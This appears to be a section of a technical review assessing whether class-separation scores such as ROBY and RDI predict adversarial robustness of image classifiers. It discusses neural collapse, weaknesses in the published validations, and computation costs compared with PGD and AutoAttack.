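Ordinary training can push class separation to its extreme. When researchers keep training a classifier long after it gets every training image right, its features often settle into a regular pattern, which Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020 and called neural collapse. The features of each class's images converge towards a single point. The class centres end up equally far from their common centre, with the largest equal angles possible between them, about 96 degrees for ten classes. The last layer's weights for each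 class line up with that class's centre, and the network in effect assigns every image to the nearest class centre.

With complete collapse, every radius is zero, so RDI reaches its maximum of 1 and the Davies-Bouldin index its minimum of 0. ROBY is undefined because all pairs of classes are equally separated. If separation implied robustness, fully collapsed networks should be extremely hard to attack. Papyan and his co-authors originally suggested that collapse helps against adversarial examples. *3D-ANC* (2025), a defence for models that recognise 3D shapes, deliberately spreads the class centres out as collapse does.

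Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested the idea directly. They trained two types of image network for 400 epochs (full passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and other datasets until the features of the training images collapsed. Then they attacked the same images with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$. The collapse vanished: grouped by true label, the attacked images formed neither tight clusters nor a regular arrangement of centres. A targeted version of the attack, which steers each image towards a chosen wrong class, succeeded on every image. (The networks classified all of these images correctly beforehand, so the rate doesn't depend on how one counts earlier mistakes.)

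When Su and colleagues regrouped the attacked images by the labels the network now gave them, the new class centres pointed in almost the same directions as the original ones. The attack had moved the images from the region of one class centre to that of another, rather than leaving them near a boundary. They call this "cluster leaping". A change to the input within the usual perturbation budget can therefore move an image's features across most of the gap that a separation score measures.

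Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, by contrast, left the collapsed pattern almost intact. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues found the same contrast in networks that each distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes (*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, 2024). They could successfully attack about 90% of the test images. For each vulnerable image, they tried 2,000 random changes, up to five times as large as the smallest successful attack. Only 2.6% of these images were ever misclassified.

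High dimension explains much of this. An adversarial change points straight at the boundary, whereas a random change in 3,072 dimensions typically moves the image towards or away from the boundary by only about 1/55 of the change's length. Sutton and colleagues prove that, near a flat boundary, the chance of a random change crossing it shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Intra-class distance has a similar limitation, because it reflects how the features vary across natural images, which may hardly vary in the direction an attacker would choose. Adding random noise to the images before measuring separation, as TDI optionally does, is unlikely to fix this.

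Su and colleagues also found collapse in adversarially trained networks, this time on both clean and attacked training images, and the class centres for the two sets of images coincided. Networks trained with TRADES, a variant that penalises any difference between the predictions for an image and for its altered version, did not collapse. Their measure of within-class spread was roughly ten times higher than with ordinary adversarial training, although they fitted the training data equally well.

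| Training method | Clean training images collapse | Attacked training images collapse | Network resists attack on training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | no | no |
| Adversarial | yes | yes | yes |
| TRADES | no | no | yes |

Collapse on clean images is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. The column for attacked images matches the last column more closely, but filling it in requires an attack, and TRADES is an exception even there.

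These results may not fully carry over to separation scores, which evaluators normally compute on test images. Su and colleagues found that test images don't fully collapse, and that they collapse less in robustly trained networks than in standard ones. If RDI followed this pattern, it would rank the more robust network lower. Some of the difference may reflect errors, because the researchers grouped images by true label and robust networks misclassify more test images. Training also doesn't always produce collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of it within a standard number of training steps on any of four image and text datasets.

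Separation and input margin can move in opposite directions as training continues. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tracked the distance from images to the boundary in pixel space. With standard training, the boundary kept moving closer to both training and test images, even late in training when error rates were already low. Collapse makes classes look better separated during that same period. The two findings come from different experiments, but together they suggest that training a standard network for longer could improve its separation score while making its images easier to attack.

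The choice of layer may matter. Su and colleagues built simple classifiers that assign an image to the nearest class centre at a given layer. In standard networks, classifiers built on early layers still got about 40% of the adversarial examples right, while those built on late layers failed. Much of the damaging stretch therefore seems to happen deep in the network, before the layers that ROBY and RDI use. But the attack targeted the full network, and an attack aimed at an early-layer classifier would probably fool it more often.

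### When feature distances would carry over

The inference from features to pixels needs a feature extractor that roughly preserves distances across the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues put this as a hypothesis. Let $x'$ be the point on the boundary closest to an image $x$. They suppose that the feature extractor acts locally as an isometry, a map that preserves distances, up to a constant factor $\kappa$:

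$$\|x-x'\| = \kappa\,\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\| .$$

Distance in input space only has to be proportional to distance in feature space along directions that lead straight towards the decision boundary. If it is, the nearest boundary point in pixel space is also the nearest one in feature space, and the input margin is $\kappa$ times the feature-space distance to the boundary. If $\kappa$ is the same for all images, both distances rank the images in the same order. The logit margin gives the same ranking if the last layer's weight vectors are also equally far apart.

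A small Lipschitz constant limits how much a network can stretch distances but not how much it can shrink them, so it is not enough. Ngnawé and colleagues note that an image farther from the boundary can still have a smaller logit margin than a closer one. The $\tanh$ network shows a milder failure. The outer inputs are three times as far from the boundary as the inner ones. With $k=1$, their features are 2.98 times as far, so the condition nearly holds. With $k=100$, their features are only 1.0001 times as far, which preserves the order but loses almost all the information about distance.

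Neural collapse spaces the last layer's weight vectors more evenly, which the logit margin requires, but it also maps images near the decision boundary and images far from it to the same point. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that collapse could destroy the relationship they rely on. They add that real networks never collapse completely, and that the small remaining deviations from the class centre encode an image's distance to the boundary, but a separation score penalizes these deviations.

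Some evidence suggests that adversarially trained models come close to the condition. In the models that Ngnawé and colleagues examined, the distance in feature space between an image and its closest adversarial example correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin. In most of these models, the logit margin ranked images in much the same order as the input margin. These correlations are compatible with a local isometry but don't establish one. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found that adversarial training moves the boundary away from images and makes it less curved, which should also help. For standard models, the leaps that Su and colleagues observed suggest that the condition fails badly.

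Ranking images within one model is also easier than comparing models, which is what ROBY and RDI are meant to do. RDI is a ratio, so it has no units. Suppose two models have the same RDI, but an attacker needs an input change of 1.0 to get from one class centre to the next in the first model and only 0.1 in the second. Images in the second model are then about ten times closer to the boundary. A fair comparison requires this scale to be similar in both models, and RDI provides no way to check that.

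If a feature extractor preserved *all* distances, RDI would equal the value computed from the raw pixels, and every model that made the same predictions would get the same score. RDI can therefore distinguish between models only if they distort distances somewhere. The score is informative about robustness only if they do so mainly within and between the classes as a whole, and leave the scale near the boundary unchanged.

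Some networks satisfy the condition by design. Brau and colleagues describe signed-distance classifiers for two classes, whose output has a gradient of length exactly 1 around the boundary. Near the boundary, the absolute value of the output equals the input margin, so the evaluator can get the margin from a single forward pass.

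## How well do the scores agree with PGD?

The evidence for ROBY and RDI is experimental, because no geometric law ties class separation to robustness. Researchers trained ordinary classifiers, scored each one, attacked them, and checked whether those with better scores resisted the attacks better. Each score agreed almost perfectly with the attack results in the study that introduced it, but ROBY's agreement disappeared when the RDI team tested it on other models. The attacks in both studies also left standard models with more accuracy than strong attacks usually do.

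Two kinds of correlation are useful here. Pearson correlation measures how close the points on a graph lie to a straight line, with 1 or −1 for a perfect fit. Rank correlation looks only at the order. For $n$ models without ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s positions in the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

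### What the inventors found

Chen and colleagues trained ten types of network, from the small LeNet to ResNet101, on each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing). They attacked all 30 models with PGD in both the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms. The Pearson correlation between the $\ell_\infty$ version of ROBY and the success rate of the $\ell_\infty$ attack was 0.89 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on MNIST and 0.97 on Fashion-MNIST. With the $\ell_2$ version and the $\ell_2$ attack, it was 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98. Matching the norm of the score to that of the attack made little difference. Averaged over the datasets, the $\ell_2$ version of ROBY correlated slightly better with the success rate of the $\ell_\infty$ attack than the $\ell_\infty$ version did (0.96 against 0.94).

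They also varied one type of network at a time. Widening a two-layer network on MNIST from 100 to 4,000 neurons lowered the ASR from 99.98% to 87.3% and ROBY from 0.550 to 0.472. Going from two layers to five lowered the ASR further, to 74.9%, and ROBY to 0.335. Four small convolutional networks on each of the three datasets gave the same kind of result.

The rankings agree even better than the Pearson correlations suggest. In the main table, ROBY, its two components and the ASR all put the ten models in the same order, in both norms and on all three datasets. This is surprising because some of the models were practically tied, and even an excellent measure of robustness would probably swap such similar models now and then. On CIFAR-10, for example, the $\ell_\infty$ success rates of MobileNetV1, ResNet50 and Inception V2 were 54.97%, 55.04% and 55.08%. If the researchers attacked all 10,000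 test images, these gaps amount to only seven and four images.

*RDI* tested six types of network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It added a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet and also tested five models that recognise spoken commands. For the image models, it averaged the success rates of four attacks: PGD, Square Attack, R-FGSM (a variant of FGSM that starts with a random step) and C&W (an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that looks for a small change that fools the model). For the speech models, it used a single attack designed for audio.

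Song and colleagues describe the correlation with ASR as strong but give no coefficient. Their published RDI values rank the models in the same order as average ASR on all six datasets, so the rank correlation is 1 each time. The Pearson correlation between RDI and accuracy under attack, calculated from the same tables, ranges from 0.81 on Tiny-ImageNet to 0.99 on speech.

This match is very unlikely to be luck, since a random ranking of six models has only a 1 in 720 chance of being exactly right. RDI also correctly ranked AlexNet as the easiest model to attack on MNIST and the hardest on CIFAR-10, so its scores don't just reflect the type of network.

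The evidence for the clustering score that predates ROBY is weaker. In *Transferability of features for neural networks links to adversarial attacks and defences*, Kotyan, Matsuki and Vargas (2022) took the ten classes of one network and correlated each class's score with the average $\ell_2$ size of the changes that an attack made. They repeated this for twelve networks and five attacks. The correlations therefore show whether the classes with tighter clusters in a network are harder to attack, but not whether networks with tighter clusters are harder to attack.

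For PGD, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to −0.76. They should be negative, because a low score means a tight cluster. The correlations were negative for all 60 combinations of network and attack, but only 12 had a p-value of 0.05 or less, and the 60 tests are far from independent. The size of a PGD change is also a poor measure of difficulty, because PGD tends to use much of its budget even when a smaller change would work. DeepFool looks for small changes, so it should be a better guide, but only one of its twelve correlations had a p-value of 0.05 or less.

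Kotyan and colleagues also tested a second score, which compares the probabilities that a network gives to an unfamiliar class with those from a network trained on that class. It often correlated more strongly, but mostly in the wrong direction, with worse-scoring classes needing larger changes. The clustering score may also be unstable. For CapsNet, which they single out as the best network, one table gives 0.43 without any defence and another gives 0.10.

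### ROBY on another team's models

Song and colleagues also computed ROBY for their own models, and their plots show that it performed badly. The rank correlations below are calculated from their published tables.

On MNIST, the models from easiest to hardest to attack were AlexNet, ResNet50, DenseNet161, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. ROBY should be highest for the easiest model, but in order of decreasing ROBY these models rank 3, 4, 5, 6, 1 and 2. MobileNetV2 and ResNet101 were therefore the least robust according to ROBY, although they withstood the attacks best. The squared rank differences add up to 48, so $\rho = 1 - 288/210 = -0.37$.

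The table gives the same calculation for every dataset. A positive value means the measure ranks the models in the right direction. The last column uses only accuracy on unattacked inputs.

| Dataset | Models | RDI | ROBY | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 1.00 | −0.09 | −0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
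| Tiny-ImageNet | 7 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Speech commands | 5 | 1.00 | −0.60 | −0.40 |

ROBY's rank correlation with PGD averages 0.01 over the six datasets, whereas Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 1 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of ROBY's values on the individual datasets does.

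The failure has at least two possible explanations. Song and colleagues may have tested a slightly different score, since the version they describe rescales more of the distances than the original pseudocode does. Chen and colleagues published their code, so running it on the RDI models would be a fairer test. Alternatively, ROBY's original success may have been specific to the models and attacks in the first study. We can't tell from the published numbers which explanation is right. Song and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their score improves on ROBY, though the same is true of most comparisons between a new method and an old one.

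### Would clean accuracy have done as well?

On CIFAR-100, ranking the six models by clean accuracy gives the same order as RDI and the attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, it puts one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. On these datasets, an evaluator could therefore have learned almost as much from clean accuracy, which is routinely reported anyway, as from RDI. Neither the ROBY paper nor the RDI paper makes this comparison.

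Part of the effect arises because Song and colleagues include images that the model already got wrong when they calculate ASR. AlexNet misclassifies 34.5% of unattacked CIFAR-100 images, while DenseNet161 misclassifies 26.4%. This difference lowers DenseNet161's ASR relative to AlexNet's for a reason unrelated to adversarial examples.

The tables allow a rough correction. Dividing a model's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that it still gets right under attack, assuming the images it got wrong stay wrong. By this measure, DenseNet121 and ResNet101 swap places on Tiny-ImageNet, and RDI's rank correlation there falls to 0.96. On the other five datasets, its ranking remains perfect.

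Clean accuracy therefore does not explain RDI's success in general. On four of the six datasets, ranking the models by clean accuracy gives the wrong order, while RDI ranks them correctly. Clean accuracy gives the right order only on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the image datasets with the most classes. The models' clean accuracies also differ most on these two, by 8 points on CIFAR-100 and 15 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with at most 3.4 on the other image datasets.

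The same holds for the original ROBY results. Chen and colleagues deliberately compared models of similar accuracy. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and resistance to the $\ell_\infty$ attack, calculated from their table, is only 0.47 on CIFAR-10, 0.28 on MNIST and 0.19 on Fashion-MNIST. Other simple baselines remain untested, such as a model's average confidence in its predictions, which also takes one pass per image.

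### The attacks were weak

A score can only be as well validated as the attack it is compared with, and the attack settings in both studies are odd.

On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues ran PGD with a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, but for only ten steps of 0.0025. Those steps can move a colour value by at most 0.025 from where the attack starts, which is a quarter of the budget and less than 8/255. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, ten steps of 0.001 were enough to use the full budget, but that budget was only 0.01, or about 2.5/255.

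The PGD settings for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST look adequate, with 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. But the results are hard to reconcile with those in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), where 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.1 reduced a small standard network's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to nearly zero. Most images were misclassified after the first step. The Fashion-MNIST models in the RDI study kept between 10% and 33% accuracy under PGD with three times the budget and twice as many steps. The networks were different, so this doesn't prove that the attack malfunctioned, but a standard network that resists a budget of 0.3 would be unusual.

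Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had a higher published success rate than PGD on all 18 models trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is another warning sign, because it normally points to masked gradients or a poorly configured PGD. On CIFAR-10, PGD's short steps are an obvious explanation, since Square Attack could use the whole budget. On the other two datasets, the cause is unclear, and the gaps are small (at most about two points).

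Averaging the four attacks makes the reference even weaker. If one attack succeeds on an image and the other three fail, the image counts as three-quarters robust, whereas AutoAttack would count it as not robust. C&W also has no fixed budget in its usual form, so including it mixes results for changes to the image of different sizes.

In the ROBY study, Chen and colleagues give a budget of 1.0 and a step size of 2 for CIFAR-10, but they don't state the pixel scale or the number of steps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1.0 lets the attacker replace the whole image, so any competent attack should succeed almost every time, yet theirs succeeded on only 38.5% of images for the most robust model. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the budget is an eighth of the usual one, and each step is twice as large as the budget, so a pixel value can only jump between the ends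 of its permitted range.

The results for the two norms are also hard to reconcile. The $\ell_2$ norm of a change is never smaller than its $\ell_\infty$ norm, so with the same budget, the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can make every change the $\ell_2$ attacker can and should succeed at least as often. Chen and colleagues state one budget per dataset, but the $\ell_2$ attack had the higher success rate on 28 of their 30 models. For MobileNetV2 on MNIST, the $\ell_2$ attack succeeded 89.1% of the time and the $\ell_\infty$ attack 65.6%. Either the budgets differed in a way the paper doesn't mention, or the $\ell_\infty$ attack missed many adversarial examples. Cinà and colleagues list unverified attack implementations among the common sources of bias in robustness tests.

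*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) follows a checklist by Carlini and colleagues and recommends using diverse attacks adapted to the model and checking that they have converged. Song and colleagues used several different attacks, but neither team reports a convergence check or a test with planted adversarial examples like the one by Zimmermann and colleagues.

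A weak attack could even agree with a separation score because both make the same mistake. An example is PGD on the earlier one-feature networks, $u=\tanh(kx)$, with inputs at ±0.05 and ±0.15. With 20 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.2, starting from the original inputs, PGD pushes all four inputs across the boundary when $k=1$, but only the two inner ones when $k=100$. At the outer inputs, $\tanh(15)$ rounds to exactly 1 in single precision, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves them.

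The ASR is thus 100% for the first network and 50% for the second, while RDI is 0.50 and 0.99995. By both measures the second network is more robust, but the two networks have identical input margins. The same saturation can produce both tight, well-separated classes and vanishing gradients.

It is unclear how much of this happened in the real experiments. Square Attack isn't affected by vanishing gradients, and it ranked the RDI models almost exactly as PGD did, so saturation is unlikely to fully explain the agreement between the scores and PGD. But the possibility of saturation makes agreement with a weak PGD attack less reassuring than it looks.

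### What a strong attack leaves to rank

Under a full-strength attack at the usual perturbation budgets, the differences between standard models mostly disappear. In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked two standard CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of AutoAttack's version of PGD at 8/255. ResNet-20 fell from 92.03% accuracy to 4.91% and ResNet-18 from 92.24% to 4.90%, which left them about one image in 10,000 apart.

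This pair is especially relevant because the two networks grouped their classes differently. ResNet-20's features gathered tightly around the class centres in several of its last layers, a form of neural collapse that extends beyond the final layer. Sun and colleagues describe ResNet-18 as lacking significant clustering. They didn't compute ROBY or RDI, but a score that rewards tight classes would probably have rated ResNet-20 as more robust, even though the two networks were about equally robust to the attack.

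In the RDI study, the six CIFAR-10 models kept between 9% and 25% accuracy, averaged over the four attacks, and RDI ranked them in the correct order. This perfect correlation depends on the attacks being weak enough to leave the models with clearly different accuracies. If a stronger attack had reduced every model to a few percent, the order would have depended on a handful of images. If it had reduced them all to zero, the models would have tied and the rank correlation would have been undefined.

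The ranking can still be meaningful. Standard models can differ in how small a change it takes to fool them, even if all of them fail at 8/255. A weak attack may pick up some of this difference, much as a strong attack at a smaller budget would. RDI may therefore predict which models have larger input margins on average. Neither study ran a direct test, which would use an attack that searches for the smallest successful change to each image and compare RDI with the median size of that change.

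Even if RDI passed, it would have modest practical value. Knowing that one standard CIFAR-10 model fails at 3/255 and another at 2/255 does little to help an evaluator decide whether to deploy the first. At the usual budgets, the large differences are between standard and adversarially trained models. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' two networks to 52.9% and 50.7% under the same attack.

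### Few models, each apparently trained once

With so few models, the correlations are uncertain. For ROBY's Pearson correlation of 0.89 across ten CIFAR-10 models, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.59 to 0.97. Even this interval assumes a random sample of models, but the researchers picked well-known designs. Neither team says whether it chose its formula before seeing how well the results matched.

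Neither paper reports training the same design several times with different random starting weights, which matters because attack results vary a lot between trained models. Four designs appear in both studies: AlexNet, MobileNetV2, ResNet50 and ResNet101. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found ResNet101 the most robust of the four and AlexNet the least. In the RDI study, AlexNet was the most robust and ResNet101 came third. The rank correlation between the two studies' attack results for the four designs is −0.8 on CIFAR-10, −0.4 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.8 on MNIST.

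The attack settings differed on CIFAR-10, but the stated PGD settings were the same on the other two datasets. Even on MNIST, where the orders are similar, PGD succeeded on 82% of images for one team's ResNet101 and on 51% for the other's. These scores rate individual trained models, so neither score has to be the same for every trained copy of a design. If one design can vary this much, a simple test would be to train twenty copies of it and check whether the score identifies the more robust ones. This would also rule out differences between designs as an explanation for any agreement.

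The models also had fairly low accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it ranged from 68% to 75% in the ROBY study and from 81% to 84% in the RDI study, whereas the standard networks of Sun and colleagues reached 92%. Better-trained networks tend to have tighter classes, at least on their training images, so their separation scores could vary less.

Both scores are calculated without running an attack, as their teams advertise, but the claim that they reflect robustness still depends on the attack used for validation. RDI's ranking matches the one from PGD alone on all five image datasets. When Square Attack or C&W alone is the reference, one neighbouring pair swaps places on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. These swaps are minor, but the researchers treat these attacks as equally good references.

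Agreement also depends on the perturbation budget. A separation score doesn't take the budget into account, so it ranks a set of models the same way at every budget. The ranking under attack can change with the budget, as Scionis and colleagues found when they varied AutoAttack's. An evaluator also can't convert a score into a robust accuracy without first attacking some comparable models. For example, an RDI of 0.39 corresponded to 13% average accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST, while an RDI of 0.36 corresponded to 25% on Tiny-ImageNet at a much smaller budget.

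As of December 2026, the RDI paper appears to contain the only published test of ROBY by another team, and no other team appears to have tested RDI. The similarly named score in Talluri's toolkit uses a different formula, so its results would not count as a replication. RobustBench already has the models for a better test, along with their robust accuracies under AutoAttack.

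## How much computation do the scores save?

Few researchers have tested separation scores independently, so the main argument for using them is that they take little computation. In the paper that introduced it, RDI took about a thirtieth as long as PGD on the same images. But an evaluator can reduce PGD's computation by attacking fewer images. Ten-step PGD on 500 images takes about as much computation as scoring a full test set of 10,000, and it measures robust accuracy directly. The scores save much more when the alternative is a strong attack, or when the model has no usable gradients.

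### Counting passes

A separation score takes one forward pass per image, while PGD takes one forward and one backward pass per step.

In training, a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains that each layer computes two gradients, one for its weights and one for its input, and that each takes about as much work as the layer's forward pass. An attack doesn't change the weights, so it needs only the input gradient. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) counts forward and backward passes as equal amounts of computation. However, attack software may still compute the weight gradients unless the evaluator turns them off. Ten-step PGD therefore takes as much computation as 20 to 30 forward passes per image. The totals below use 30, which makes the scores' savings look larger.

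Measured times roughly agree with these counts. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), five steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 network took 4.1 times as long as one step. *RobustSeiz* (2026), an audit of models that detect epileptic seizures in brain recordings, found that a one-step attack took about twice as long as an ordinary run.

### The published timings

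Song and colleagues timed RDI and PGD on six types of network, averaging over five image datasets. RDI took 4.43 seconds on average. They report an average of 133.39 seconds for PGD, 30 times as long, but the six PGD times in their table average 117.55 seconds, which is 26.5 times as long. The ratio ranges from 3.4 for AlexNet to 33 for DenseNet161.

The number of passes through the network implies a larger saving than the measured times show. The paper's PGD attack ran for 40 steps on two datasets and 10 on the other three, an average of 22 steps, or 44 forward and backward passes. The gap probably comes from fixed overhead, such as loading the images. Judging by AlexNet's PGD time, one pass over the test set should take about 0.3 seconds, but RDI took 3.38 seconds. Most of that time must have gone on something other than running the network.

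Chen and colleagues report a larger saving for ROBY. Averaged over ten networks, ROBY took 202 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, while PGD took 31,481 milliseconds, about 156 times as long. On MNIST, ROBY took 189 milliseconds and PGD took 16,001, about 85 times as long. Song and colleagues measured about 4 seconds for ROBY on the same datasets, including the time to run the images through the network.

ROBY's pseudocode starts from ready-made feature vectors, so Chen and colleagues may have left the forward pass out of ROBY's reported time. The MNIST times don't show whether they did. Forty steps of PGD take 80 passes, one forward and one backward per step, so each pass over the test set took about 200 milliseconds. That is roughly the total time reported for ROBY, 189 milliseconds. If that total includes the forward pass, almost no time is left for computing the distances. If it doesn't, adding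 the forward pass would reduce ROBY's speedup over PGD from a factor of 85 to about 41.

### Why ROBY slows down with more classes

With ten classes, ROBY and RDI take about the same time. The gap widens quickly as the number of classes grows:

| Dataset | Classes | Pairs of classes | RDI (seconds) | ROBY (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 45 | 3.43 | 3.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4,950 | 4.12 | 19.84 |
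| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 19,900 | 8.82 | 220.22 |

Part of the reason is that ROBY measures a distance for every pair of classes, while RDI measures one per class. (RDI's own slowdown on Tiny-ImageNet probably comes from the larger images and the added vision transformer.)

But the number of pairs can't fully explain ROBY's 220 seconds. From 100 to 200 classes, the number of pairs quadruples, while ROBY's extra time over RDI grows thirteenfold, from 16 to 211 seconds. At 200 classes, the extra time is more than 10 milliseconds per pair, far longer than subtracting two short lists of numbers should take. Even with 2,048 features, computing the distances for all 19,900 pairs takes only about 41 million multiplications, fewer than ResNet50 needs to classify one Tiny-ImageNet image. Song and colleagues probably timed an inefficient program, and a better one should remove most of RDI's 25-fold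 advantage.

### Attacking fewer images

Neither team compares its score with PGD on a random sample of the test set. Ten-step PGD on 500 images costs at most $500 \times 30 = 15{,}000$ forward passes, against 10,000 for scoring the full test set. If the attack leaves a share $p$ of $n$ sampled images correctly classified, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For 500 images, the error is 4.4 percentage points at a robust accuracy of 50% and 2.6 points at 10%, measured against the accuracy that the same attack would give on all images.

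Song and colleagues measured times that allow a rough comparison in seconds. The last column assumes that they attacked 10,000 images per dataset and that PGD's time is proportional to the number of images.

| Model | RDI, all images | PGD, all images | PGD, 500 images (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3.4 | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.1 | 65.8 | 3.3 |
| ResNet50 | 3.6 | 108.5 | 5.4 |
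| DenseNet121 | 4.6 | 138.7 | 6.9 |
| ResNet101 | 5.4 | 162.9 | 8.1 |
| DenseNet161 | 6.6 | 218.0 | 10.9 |

On average, RDI would save about a second and a half. For AlexNet, the attack would be faster than the score.

An evaluator could compute the separation score from 500 images too, which would restore most of the saving. With ten classes, this leaves about 50 images per class, which is probably enough. With 200 classes, it leaves two or three, which is too few to locate the class centres reliably. A centre calculated from two images lies halfway between them, so the class looks tighter than it is. In high dimensions, the measured radius would typically be about 71% of the true one. PGD doesn't have this problem because it tests each image separately.

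A sample of 500 images is too small to rank models that are nearly tied, though attacking both models on the same images helps. If the two models' results differ on 10% of the images, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 2.8 points. That is small enough to distinguish a standard model from an adversarially trained one, since the two often differ by tens of points.

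PGD also takes less computation if it stops working on an image as soon as the model misclassifies it. Suppose the model misclassifies nine out of ten images after the first step and the rest need all ten steps. The average is then about two steps per image instead of ten. In Durgule's test on Fashion-MNIST, a standard network misclassified most images after one step. The scores therefore save least on standard models, the ones their inventors mainly used to validate them.

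Sampling is already common in attack-based research. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model, which gave a margin of error of about 3 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* attacked only a quarter of the images and also cut the steps per attack from 100 to 40.

### What a strong attack costs

Ten steps of PGD are a weak test, so a fair comparison should also include attacks that researchers trust. Melamed and colleagues counted the passes that AutoAttack makes for an image that survives all four of its attacks:

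- The cross-entropy version of PGD takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes.
- The other version of PGD tries nine target classes, for 900 forward and 900 backward passes.
- FAB takes 1,827 forward and 900 backward passes.
- Square Attack takes 5,000 forward passes.

AutoAttack takes up to 9,727 passes per image, more than half of them for Square Attack. Images that it breaks early need fewer. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that running AutoAttack often takes longer than training the model.

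Xie and colleagues timed several attacks on 10,000 images with Swin-B, a vision transformer, on one graphics card. PGD with 100 steps took 766 seconds, and AutoAttack took 22,328 seconds, or more than six hours. AutoAttack may usually take even longer, because here it changed the model's prediction on 83% of the images and could drop them early. For a million images and five models, they estimated that AutoAttack would take several months, so they didn't run it.

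Their own Probability Margin Attack (PMA) took 718 seconds. It works like PGD, but its loss is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. On 29 adversarially trained models, the robust accuracy it measured was never more than 0.4 percentage points above AutoAttack's. Combining it with a targeted version of PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, in a quarter of the time.

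MALT, the attack by Melamed and colleagues, saves time by choosing its target classes better. AutoAttack tries the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. MALT divides each class's logit gap by how fast the gap changes with the image. For a linear classifier, this gives the exact distance to the boundary. MALT then runs PGD towards the nine classes that are closest by this measure. This takes 1,900 passes at most, and MALT was 3.4 to 5.2 times faster than AutoAttack in practice. On nine robust models, it matched AutoAttack's result or lowered robust accuracy slightly further.

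Other teams have also reduced the computation needed. Liu and colleagues limited their automatically built ensembles to 1,000 steps. In $\ell_2$, an ensemble by Scionis and colleagues, limited to 4,000 passes, matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 models, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) mentions the Minimum-Margin Attack, which aims for reliable estimates with much less computation.

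The table compares the maximum costs, with each backward pass counted as two forward passes.

| Evaluation | Images | Forward passes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Separation score | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 500 | 15,000 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| PMA, 100 steps | 500 | 150,000 |
| MALT | 500 | 1.5 million |
| AutoAttack | 500 | 5.8 million |
| AutoAttack | 10,000 | 116 million |

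Compared with strong attacks, the scores save a lot of computation even if the evaluator attacks only 500 images. Whether this matters depends on how long the attacks would take. At the speeds Xie and colleagues measured, 500 images would take about 36 seconds with PMA and 19 minutes with AutoAttack. Someone deciding whether to deploy a single model usually has time for either.

### Where the saving still matters

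An architecture search, in which a program looks for a good network design, may compare thousands of candidates. If it trains each one from scratch, testing robustness adds little computation. Training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 100 epochs takes about 15 million forward passes, and PGD on 500 images adds only 0.1%. But many searches avoid this training by letting the candidates share weights, so testing becomes a large part of the total computation. For 10,000 candidates, PGD on 500 images each would take 150 million forward passes, and a separation score on the same images would take 5 million. The search could then run attacks on only the best-scoring candidates. The score would have to rank designs reliably, though, and other measures made for this purpose also take little computation.

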